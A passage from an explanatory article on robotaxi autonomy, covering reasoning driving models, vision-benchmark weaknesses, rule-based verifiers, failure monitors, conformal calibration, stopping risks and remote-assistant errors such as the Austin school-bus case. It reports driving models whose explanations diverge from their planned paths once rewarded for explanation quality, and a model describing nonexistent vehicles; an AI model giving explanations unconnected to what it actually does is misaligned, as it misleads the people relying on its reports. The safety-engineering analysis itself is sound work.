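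When NVIDIA then rewarded the model only for good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the consistency score fell to 0.53 and the path error increased slightly. A further reward for matching the path to the explanation raised consistency to 0.85 and reduced the error. Close encounters fell most, from 6.2% to 3.7%, when NVIDIA added a separate safety reward.

A high consistency score doesn't prove that the explanation controls the path. The network that produces the path also receives the images, so a red light could influence both outputs without the explanation affecting the path. A stronger test would change the explanation but not the images, then check whether the path changed.

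Models can also invent causes. NVIDIA's researchers warn that a model trained to imitate written explanations may mention things that aren't in the scene. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that when pedestrians were walking along the road ahead, SimLingo often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. It planned to slow down, but it collided in 87% of these runs.

### Can the models see reliably enough?

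Reasoning doesn't help much if the model has misread the image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average score fell to 85.8%.

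Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, and some involved partly hidden objects. A car needs the same perceptual skills to interpret a row of cones or a pointing arm. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a consistent success rate of 90.2% on the vision questions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 62.4%.

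More reasoning helped Google's Gemini 4 Carbon far less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistent success rate rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

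Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered wrongly during development, so the error rates are higher than they would be for typical pictures. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions in each group correctly. The models were not specialised for driving and mostly worked from still images, whereas a car captures the same scene many times a second and could disregard an occasional misreading. Disregarding occasional errors would solve only part of the problem, because about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

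### How long can a car spend reasoning?

On a powerful NVIDIA workstation chip, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce an explanation and a path. The explanation was about 40 tokens long and took 70 of those milliseconds. This is fast enough for normal driving, but it leaves time for only a sentence or two of reasoning.

Alpamayo 1.5 runs much more slowly on less powerful hardware. In *Patronus* (Pal, 2026), a compressed version took between 8.4 and 24 seconds per answer on a single consumer graphics card, with a median of about 11. A car travelling at 30 mph covers almost 150 metres in 11 seconds. The model plans a path only 6.4 seconds ahead, so the path would usually be out of date before the car received it.

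Some systems therefore let a fast planner drive while a slower model reasons in the background. This setup suits a car stopped at a blocked street, where the slower model might replace some of the help that remote assistants now give.

*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a large cloud-based model to describe hazards and advise a smaller driving model. The researchers report better path planning than competing methods on Waymo's rare-event dataset. But they prepared the descriptions in advance, so their test doesn't show whether the advice would reach a moving car in time.

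### Putting a rule-based check before the controls

Engineers can also limit the harm from a model's mistakes by checking its output before it reaches the steering and brakes. In Pal's design, a rule-based planner proposes up to six actions, such as staying in lane, moving slightly left or making an emergency stop. It rules out any path that comes too close to an obstacle, and Alpamayo 1.5 chooses from the rest. If the model outputs a different action, the planner must confirm that it is physically safe.

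Patronus is also meant to take over one of the remote assistant's jobs. If the car gets stuck, Alpamayo proposes a short escape manoeuvre, and the planner carries it out at about 3.4 mph.

Pal audited the system over 36 simulated drives totaling about 33 minutes. The check on unusual requests never rejected anything, because another part of the software had already converted every answer into one of the approved options. The car used its default lane-keeping option 91% of the time and spent 23% of the time waiting for an escape plan. The drives therefore give almost no evidence of whether the check works, and the car could still get stuck for long periods. Pal plans changes to fix these faults.

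*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a similar layer to existing driving models. A separate detection system looks for objects the driving model may have missed, partly by comparing camera and lidar data. A rule-based verifier then scores each proposed path for collision risk, lane keeping and progress. If no path passes, a general vision-language model picks a manoeuvre from a fixed library that includes braking, creeping forward and reversing. That manoeuvre must also pass the verifier.

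On Fail2Drive, this layer improved all three driving models the researchers tried, and it raised driving scores more on the unfamiliar routes. Most of the newly successful routes had previously ended in collisions. The researchers had also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and fixed obstacles, so better perception may explain part of the gain. In some cases, the car avoided a collision but stopped because the system found no safe way to continue, and a person might then have to free it.

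A verifier can enforce only the rules its designers gave it, and only for things the car has detected. Patronus gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator, but a real car can't. A rule against collisions would have stopped a car from hitting the wall with the printed road if lidar had revealed the wall, but it would not keep a car out of an empty closed lane. Keeping the car out requires a rule about closures and software that recognises them. Pal's system also ranks avoiding a collision above obeying traffic law, so it could still cross a line of cones to avoid another vehicle.

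### What have these models shown on public roads?

NVIDIA put Alpamayo-R1 in a test car and reports that it drove through complex city traffic without human intervention. In the published example, the car stops at a red light and turns when the light changes to green. The test shows that the model can run fast enough to drive a real vehicle. NVIDIA gave no mileage or crash rate, and a short test would be very unlikely to include an event that occurs once in 10 million miles.

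Robotaxi companies are working on similar models. Tang and colleagues describe EMMA, a model Waymo built on Google's Gemini that represents objects and driving paths as text. Strong research results from such a model don't show how it would perform in a driverless taxi. None of these studies reports road results from Tesla, Zoox, Baidu, Pony.ai or Aurora.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing how much remote help cars need per mile on the same streets before and after a company introduces a reasoning model or synthetic training data. If they needed less help, without more collisions or traffic violations, the new methods would have replaced some human work. A higher benchmark score can't show that, because a model's average can improve while it still fails in the few situations where people have to step in.

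## Can a car tell when it needs help, and is stopping safe?

Remote assistants usually step in only when a car requests help, so a car that doesn't detect that it needs help will keep driving without it. Koopman thinks this explains many robotaxi incidents. Paoletto mentions no request for help from the three Waymos that drove into the closure on Highway 101.

A car that recognises it is in difficulty still needs something safe to do, and it usually stops. Avoiding stops for false alarms becomes more important as the harm a stop causes increases.

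### How a car can measure its own doubt

Networks can be highly confident about things they never saw in training, so researchers calculate separate warning scores.

One method is to train several networks on different random samples of the same data and compare their predictions. Suppose five networks predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds. For an ordinary cyclist, the predictions might fall within 20 centimetres of each other, because the networks all learned much the same thing from the training data. For a cyclist carrying a door, they might spread over three metres. The car calculates the variance of the predictions and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned controllers, treats this disagreement as a sign of gaps in the training data but not as a complete measure of abnormality. If all five networks learned the same error from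 the data, they will make much the same wrong prediction.

Another method measures how far a scene is from the training data. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it makes a decision. Engineers record the features of the training scenes and calculate how unusual each new scene's features are. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for how much each feature normally varies. A difference of 5 units is ordinary for a feature that usually varies by 10, but very unusual for one that usually varies by 1. This method needs no examples of failure, but an unfamiliar scene isn't always difficult. For example, a bright purple van may produce unusual features and still be easy to avoid.

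A third method uses reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. If it is trained only on ordinary scenes, it should rebuild those well and strange ones badly, so the squared difference between the original and the copy serves as the score. A related method predicts what will happen next and compares the prediction with what happens. This can reveal strange behaviour as well as strange objects, but the car can't measure the error until the event has happened.

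*OOD-RL-Bench* warns that a powerful autoencoder can also rebuild unfamiliar images well. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes this problem in inspection robots. The underlying model had been trained to reconstruct video, and it did this so well that even a recording of a failure produced little error. Of the measures tested, Mahalanobis distance performed best, although it tended to overfit the calibration examples. For most of the others, the scores for normal and abnormal cases overlapped, so any threshold would misclassify some cases.

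### Do the scores predict mistakes?

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested warning scores on real driving data. One test used a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The researchers measured each warning score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

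The best score based on distance from the training data reached 0.729. A monitor trained on examples of failure, using the network's internal features, reached 0.780. A monitor that used only the finished lane map did best, at 0.825. It could detect signs such as low confidence, odd lane widths and duplicate lanes. Even after the researchers discarded the 40% of frames this monitor rated riskiest, about 23% of the remaining frames were failures.

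Unfamiliarity is related to error, but a monitor trained on examples of errors predicts them better. That monitor can learn only from failures that someone has recorded and labelled, and the test frames came from the same dataset as the training frames. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would work better on a new type of failure.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

A warning score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one using past examples and, under certain assumptions, guarantees how often it will fail.

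Suppose engineers want a detector to catch at least 90% of planned paths that would end in a collision. They collect 99 such paths that the detector did not train on and record the safety score it gives each one. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 90th. The car then raises an alarm for any path that scores at or below the threshold. When the next dangerous path is ranked with these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90 and causing an alarm.

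The guarantee limits missed dangers even if the detector is bad, but it doesn't limit false alarms. A bad detector will need a threshold that also flags a great many safe paths.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 paths is equally likely. This holds if the new path comes from the same mix of situations as the 99 old ones. If the old paths all come from dry days, the guarantee doesn't cover the first snowstorm. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a detector that catches every dangerous path in sunshine and half of those in fog can still meet the 90% target if fog is rare enough.

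High targets also require many recorded dangers, and rare events may never provide enough. By the same counting argument, a 99% target needs at least 99 examples and a 99.9% target at least 999. With fewer, the formula sets an infinite threshold and the car raises an alarm for every path.

Engineers can instead calibrate a failure detector on normal operation, as *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does for robots. This limits false alarms but can't guarantee what share of failures the detector will catch.

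In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to driving in the CARLA simulator. They drew a car's planned path on its front-camera image and asked a general vision-language model whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. They aimed to catch 90% of unsafe paths.

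| Model | Unsafe paths caught, before and after calibration | False alarms on safe paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.6%; 89.6% | 0.3%; 51.8% |
| Cosmos | 39.1%; 88.4% | 1.9%; 44.5% |

Calibration turned two unreliable judges into detectors that came close to the target. But a car that raised a false alarm for about half of its safe paths would request help almost constantly. Such a detector might be useful for triggering a second automated check.

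The test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios, so the examples were probably not exchangeable. Marques and colleagues partly compensated by giving more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the current one. With the same threshold for every scene, the detectors caught only 77.5% and 80.5% of unsafe paths.

### What happens when conditions change

Conformal prediction can be accurate on familiar data. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that its uncertainty estimates for highway traffic closely matched a 95% target after calibration.

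A test in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows how the match can fail. The test used nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. A simple model predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later by assuming they would keep the same speed and heading. The researchers then drew a circle around each prediction, large enough to contain the true position 90% of the time.

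The circle calibrated on vehicles driving straight had a radius of about 20 metres, but it contained the true position of turning vehicles only 66.9% of the time. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference, because this model's errors depended mainly on how vehicles moved. A company therefore can't judge how unfamiliar a place will be to its software just by how different the place looks to people.

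Enlarging the circle to about 30 metres restored 90% coverage on turns, but the researchers had to specify in advance how large a change to allow for. Engineers have no good basis for choosing that number for an event they haven't imagined.

Calibration can also become too cautious. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a different method calibrated on slow nuScenes traffic covered 99.8% of outcomes in fast traffic, against a target of 90%. This kind of error could cause a help detector to request help needlessly.

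Both studies concern ordinary changes. A robotaxi's software would predict turns far better than the simple model did, but it will also have to handle situations more unusual than a left turn.

### How many needless requests are acceptable?

Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, and its cars meet a situation they can't handle once per 1,000 miles, or 4,000 times a week. A detector that catches 99% of these situations misses 40 a week. If it also raises one false alarm per 100 miles, it makes 40,000 unnecessary requests for help a week. About 9% of its requests then come from cars that need help.

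Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The table shows this tradeoff, assuming that the car checks its situation 10 times a mile and that the scores for ordinary and difficult situations form two bell curves of equal width. The 99% row matches the figures above, and the other rows show what the same detector would do with different thresholds.

| Difficult situations caught | Missed per week | Needless requests per week |
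|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 4 | 400,000 |
| 99% | 40 | 40,000 |
| 95.5% | about 180 | 4,000 |
| 87.5% | about 500 | 400 |

Only a better score can reduce both kinds of error at once. If the two curves were one standard deviation further apart, the detector could miss about two situations a week while still making 40,000 needless requests.

This imaginary detector is already extremely good, with an AUROC above 0.9999. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with the best lane monitor's AUROC of 0.825 would have to flag about 84% of ordinary checks to catch 99% of difficult situations. Robotaxi companies' detectors may be far better than this, because half-metre lane errors are much more common than situations that require human help and may be harder to detect. But a detector with a modest benchmark score can fall far short of what a driverless fleet needs.

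The harm from a needless request depends on what the car does while it waits. A car that can keep driving safely in the meantime can request help early and often, provided the company has enough staff. But if cars stop in their lanes for a minute each time, 40,000 needless requests a week would leave them stopped for a total of 667 hours.

Koopman warns that companies endanger people if they treat a low request rate as a goal in itself. A company can reduce the rate by raising the threshold for requesting help, without making its cars more capable.

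A car could also decide whether to ask for help based on how useful a person's answer would be. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compares fixed rules, such as asking when a robot has moved too slowly for a set time, with a policy that learns from past data when human help is valuable. In tests with exploration robots, those using the learned policy made more progress per request, and their operators' workload fell. A similar policy for cars might ask about an oddly placed cone, which a person can easily interpret, but not about a camera image washed out by the sun. It would still need good examples of situations where asking matters.

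### When stopping lowers the risk

Stopping prevents most of the damage a car can do by hitting something, because that damage depends on the car's speed. If a sensor fails on a quiet street with space at the kerb, the car can pull over, collect more data and give a remote assistant time to look at the situation.

But Tandon and colleagues point out that this fallback relies on other road users being able to adapt to a stationary car. On a freeway they may not have time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 104 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 26 metres from 25 mph. A car that stops in a freeway lane just beyond a bend may therefore be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

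A car stopped in a junction can block several streams of traffic and lead drivers to steer around it into each other's way. If it blocks an ambulance, the person most at risk may be a patient several streets away. The car's sensors may detect nothing wrong, because no collision is about to happen.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, emphasise that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available, which may still be unacceptably risky. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might need to stop, including crashes, power failures, sudden ice, fog and a lost radio connection. Some of these also make stopping more dangerous. Fog hides the car from drivers behind it, and without a radio connection nobody can assist remotely.

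Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that judges a stop by how often it happens, how dangerous the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. A risky position might be tolerable if one car stops there once a year for 30 seconds, but not if cars from a fleet stop there every night and wait half an hour for a crew.

Someone must also decide when the car can leave. It could stay put, rejoin traffic or drive slowly to a better place, and the right choice depends on whether the original problem has gone. European Union rules let the car's self-checks, a human operator or both confirm that it has. An international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires human interaction before a car resumes driving. Kröger and Brettin find that neither the regulations nor the standards explain in detail how to move a stopped car back into traffic.

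They think better software could support operators or even do some of their work, but that outside help seems indispensable at least while these cars are first coming into use. They also expect operators to make mistakes, because an operator may have to understand a complicated scene quickly after a long period with little to do. Their article covers privately owned cars and systematically analyzes scenarios, but it doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

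### What happened when cars stopped in public

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 reports of robotaxis that stopped badly or mishandled people and emergencies. Five came from a California Assembly hearing in April 2024. The rest came from local television stations, the news site Axios, San Francisco's transport agency and a filing by the city.

In 2023 about 10 robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked traffic. The transport agency also described repeated unplanned stops that held up buses, light rail and streetcars. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution, which may have been reasonable, but they stopped in bad places and partly blocked the road, including a ramp.

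Tandon and colleagues sorted the reports by the part of the driving system that seemed to have failed. They attributed five at least partly to perception, six to planning and seven to control, counting seven of the reports in two categories each. These labels are educated guesses, because a public report rarely contains enough information to tell which part failed. For example, a car that stops in front of an ambulance may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but found no path out of the way.

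The collection shows that stopping can cause several kinds of harm, but not how often. Tandon and colleagues call it a small sample and note that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. One entry concerns a food delivery robot, another summarises many separate stops, and a few describe cars that should have stopped but kept driving. The collection also lacks successful stops, which rarely make the news.

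### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then hit her too. The robotaxi tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her along the road.

According to Koopman, the manoeuvre was meant to make the scene safer after the crash, but the car did not account for the trapped woman. It moved without waiting for remote help, and the movement caused her serious further injury.

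Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision with another car, because it clears the lane and reduces the risk of a second crash. It was the wrong response here, and the car chose it because its understanding of the scene was false. This is a general weakness of fallbacks, since a car often needs one when its perception has failed.

A better uncertainty score might not have prevented the dragging. If software misinterprets a crash but assigns high confidence to that interpretation, the score won't trigger a request for help. A fixed rule would be more reliable. For example, a car could stay still after any contact with a person, or any unexplained impact, until a human has checked around and underneath it. The rule would leave some cars blocking a lane after harmless bumps, and it would work only if the car detected the impact.

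Tandon and colleagues' table records that a car dragged a pinned pedestrian, but in their discussion they blame a sudden stop for the harm. Koopman's account fits the table better. The car dragged her because it moved again, so engineers should make cars less likely to move after a crash. Making cars less likely to stop would make sense if stopping had caused the harm.

### What else could the car do?

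A car in difficulty could slow down and keep going. Kröger and Brettin describe proposals for restricted operating domains, in which a car with reduced abilities may still drive under tighter limits, such as a lower speed in freezing weather. Driving slowly keeps the lane open and gives a remote assistant more time to respond. At 10 mph, a car covers about 45 metres in 10 seconds, compared with 134 metres at 30 mph. On a freeway, though, a very slow car is almost as hazardous as a stopped one.

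Caution can also prevent a car from finishing its journey. In a simulator test reported in *AutoAgent0*, a driving model's success rate fell from 75% to 60% on ordinary routes and from 52.5% to 32.5% on unfamiliar ones when researchers made it slow down if it was unsure which path to take. The test used only 80 routes of each type, with one attempt per route, but the results don't support the idea that slowing down is enough when a car is unsure.

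Checking each path against fixed safety rules produced a better trade-off. Collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, while the success rate fell slightly, from 63.4% to 60%. Better object detection then raised success to 74% and cut collisions to 0.05 per route. When the car could also manoeuvre around blockages, it completed 83.4% of routes, but collisions rose to 0.145 per route, bringing back some of the risk that stopping had removed.

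Cars could also choose better places to stop. *AutoAgent0* cites earlier planners that always keep a workable fallback available, so the car doesn't have to find one after something goes wrong. A car with such a planner might wait before a junction until there is room to clear it, or leave a freeway at the last exit before a storm. Digital maps of kerb rules could help, but Tandon and colleagues note that they lack real-time records of temporary obstructions. The car would still have to see whether a fire engine needed the space.

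When a car has stopped in the wrong place, emergency crews could show it where to go instead of getting in and moving it themselves, as the officer in Austin did. One gesture-recognition system that Tandon and colleagues describe correctly interpreted traffic controllers' signals almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. They also cite an independent review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that some commercial robotaxis already respond to police gestures.

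The 97% figure comes from controlled conditions with a limited set of standard gestures, and smoke or a passing vehicle could hide the signal. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the software should estimate both the probability that it has read the gesture correctly and the probability that the person has authority. The planner could then obey a firefighter at once and refer a doubtful case to a remote assistant, as long as the car correctly identifies which cases are doubtful.

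## How well do human supervisors catch the failures?

To stop a failure, a supervisor has to notice it, work out what to do and act before anyone gets hurt. A person in the driver's seat can act within a second or two if they are paying attention. A remote assistant needs several seconds and usually sees nothing until the car sends a request.

### Watching a car that rarely fails

Many failures of a Level 2 car come without warning because the software hasn't detected them, as in some Tesla crashes in poor visibility. The driver then has to infer the failure from what the car does or doesn't do.

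Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 65 mph approaches stationary traffic. If it normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it starts braking about 140 metres away. An alert driver who brakes hard needs about 104 metres to stop. That leaves the driver 36 metres, or slightly more than a second, to conclude that the car isn't going to brake. Someone who has watched it brake correctly a thousand times will probably wait longer than that.

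Koopman lists "automation complacency" among the problems of remote safety driving, in which a person watches a car continuously from a distance and takes over if it goes wrong. After a long time with nothing to do, the person reacts more slowly when the computer makes a mistake, though Koopman doesn't say how much more slowly. Someone in the driver's seat has the same dull job, but with a better view and no wireless delay.

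A hypothetical system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year sees about one a year, stays wary and catches 99% of them, so one mistake per million miles goes uncaught. An update then makes mistakes ten times rarer. The owner now sees one about every eight years, relaxes and catches only 80%, so one mistake per 500,000 miles goes uncaught, twice the earlier rate. The update makes driving safer only if the owner still catches more than 90% of the mistakes.

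An employer can do more about inattention than a car owner can. The companies' replies to Senator Markey describe how they do this for their remote staff. May Mobility gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla limits its assistants to about 7.5 hours of active work per shift and uses software to detect distraction. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. The replies don't include error rates by hour of shift, which would show whether any of these schedules is good enough.

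Waymo's agents avoid some of the monotony because they answer requests instead of watching cars. But an agent who joins in the middle of a scene has to work out what is happening. Koopman warns that remote staff see less than a person in the car would, and may not have enough time to understand the situation.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms on the driver's side. The street has two through-lanes each way and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

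An empty Waymo in the left eastbound lane approached a school bus from the opposite direction and stopped. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane between the two vehicles. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth driver passed on the Waymo's other side. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another driver followed the Waymo, and nobody crashed.

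The NTSB published this account in March and has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also looking at an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

The public account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". The three vehicles that passed between the Waymo and the bus may have briefly blocked the view. The question also had two parts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and the agent could have meant "No" for either. Or the agent may have made a careless mistake.

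Senator Markey's staff asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The connection normally lags by a fraction of a second, while a bus keeps its stop arms out for much longer.

### Why didn't the car reject the advice?

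All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office concluded that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance.

The assurance may still be true for some kinds of advice. In Motional's example, the car would stay put if an object were in the path an agent had suggested, and the car can check for such an object with its own sensors. In Austin, the lane ahead of the Waymo was apparently clear, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might cross. The rule that guards against this applied only if the bus had its signals on, and the car had asked the agent whether it did.

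The weight a car gives an agent's answer should depend on the car's own estimate beforehand. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the signals are on, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance falls to about 2%, and driving on seems reasonable. If the initial estimate had been 99%, the same "No" would reduce it only to 50%, and the car should keep waiting. Waymo hasn't published how its software combines an agent's answer with the car's own evidence.

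A wrong "No" could kill a child, while a needless wait behind a parked bus wastes a minute, so a company could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a school bus. If each agent were wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since a confusing question or a blocked camera could mislead both agents.

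The Austin error wasn't the first. Koopman describes a Waymo that drove through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. There were no reports of injuries.

Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the companies have disclosed little that would help. Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated their answers as confidential, and Tesla didn't address the question in its published reply. Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with regulators.

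Even a low error rate would regularly produce wrong answers. Hubbard's analysis of California's data found that Waymo's remote staff helped at roughly 160,000 stops in a single quarter. If they gave a wrong answer at one stop in a thousand, they would have given about 160 that quarter. Most would probably be harmless, such as sending a car the long way round a parked van.

Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time. After a mistake, it immediately withdraws the agent's certification and requires retraining. In 2025 it paid for an outside audit by TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that its practices followed an industry guideline on remote assistance. These measures are sensible, but timing agents may encourage them to hurry. Koopman imagines a badly paid agent with a timer running who presses "proceed" without looking properly.

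He also objects to how companies assign responsibility. If the computer is officially the driver and the assistant only advises it, an assistant's careless answer could contribute to a death for which nobody is accountable. He would hold the manufacturer responsible for any negligent driving while the computer is engaged, including when it accepts bad advice, and he strongly opposes blaming assistants for the system's failures.

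### How much does the delay matter?

Markey's staff collected figures for the one-way delay between a car and its remote staff. A dash means that their report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the person, 80 to the car | – |
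| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats this range as a sign that each company has set its own safety threshold. It also acknowledges that no research or federal standard establishes what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving.

These differences hardly matter for a stopped car. Waymo's Philippine centres add about 0.2 seconds, compared with its American ones, to an exchange that takes several seconds. The total delay is more of a problem, because a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers seven metres in five seconds, enough to cross two lanes. An agent's "clear" can therefore be out of date when it arrives, wherever the agent sits, so the car has to check again before it moves.

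Delay matters much more for Tesla because it was the only one of the seven companies that reported letting remote staff drive, though only at low speed. Its system checks connection quality before accepting their commands. Tesla didn't give Markey an average or worst-case delay, so outsiders can't judge how much safety margin its speed limits leave.

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's staff argue that road rules differ between countries and that foreign centres may fall outside US data-protection law. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on the rules where its cars drive, and that only its American staff deal with collisions, police and other complex events. The two documented wrong answers don't settle the argument, because the Austin agent was in Michigan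 and Koopman doesn't say where the agent in the 2024 case was.

In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the industry, Markey (2026) objected to the lack of oversight but conceded that remote operators may be "an important redundancy mechanism". His office announced that he was preparing a bill to set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is allowed and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

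### How many people does a fleet need?

The average number of busy assistants equals the number of cars, times how often each one asks for help, times how long each request takes. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the requests add up to 90,000 seconds of work an hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so 25 assistants are busy on average.

Requests arrive at random, so the company needs some spare staff. If the requests are independent, the number of busy assistants varies by about five, the square root of the average. A team of 35 would be enough about 98% of the time, so Waymo's team of about 70 would have been plenty.

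The assumption of independence does not hold in a blackout, because every car in the area meets the same problem at once. If all 3,000 cars requested help every three minutes, answering them would keep 500 people busy. Seventy agents can answer only 140 requests a minute, so each car would get an answer about once every 21 minutes. It would drive for three of those minutes and stand still for the other 18.

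A blackout in one city is less extreme but would still be too much for 70 agents. If 829 cars requested help every three minutes and the other 2,171 did so once an hour, the company would need about 156 agents. With only 70 and a single queue, every request would take about five minutes, including those from cars in cities that still had power.

Hiring more agents is a poor remedy for this, since they would have nothing to do on most days. Reducing the number of questions works better. If each of the 829 cars sent a question every 10 minutes instead of every three, the whole fleet would keep about 60 agents busy, which the existing team could handle. Companies can also take cars off the road. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are in real time and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

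### American and Chinese ratios

Waymo declined to give Markey its ratio of assistants to cars, but its other figures imply about one assistant on duty for every 43 cars. The other six letters don't include enough information to calculate a ratio.

Pony.ai went from one remote safety operator for every 20 cars to one for every 30, according to *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Its fleet had 1,975 cars at the end of June, according to AutoTechInsight's report on the company's results (2026). If all of them were running, Pony.ai would need about 66 operators at the new ratio, compared with 99 at the old one. It would have needed about 660 under the earlier Chinese requirement of roughly one operator for every three cars, which Human Progress describes.

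These ratios don't show whose cars are better. Pony.ai's operators and Waymo's agents may do different jobs, and Waymo's figure leaves out staff such as those who talk to riders. The companies may also count cars differently, since some cars in any fleet are charging or parked. A company can also raise its ratio by making people wait longer for help. Given the arithmetic above, it would probably be more useful to disclose the longest wait on the worst day of the year.

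Companies have a financial reason to assign more cars to each supervisor. Huxiu lists this, along with cheaper hardware, as central to how Pony.ai's cars reached break-even in Shenzhen and Guangzhou. In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company’s path in autonomous driving*, Peng predicts that the number of staff per vehicle won't rise significantly even if the fleet grows quickly. That is plausible for everyday requests, which become rarer as the software improves, but less reassuring for a storm or a power cut, when more cars in a bigger fleet will need help at once.

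### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that they could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small.

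According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At around 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number. Agents fell behind, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park the cars or send them back to depots faster.

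At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. One car could stop several times, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some news reports and city documents is a count of stops, not cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

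In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported 62 retrievals by Waymo's crews or tow trucks and two by first responders.

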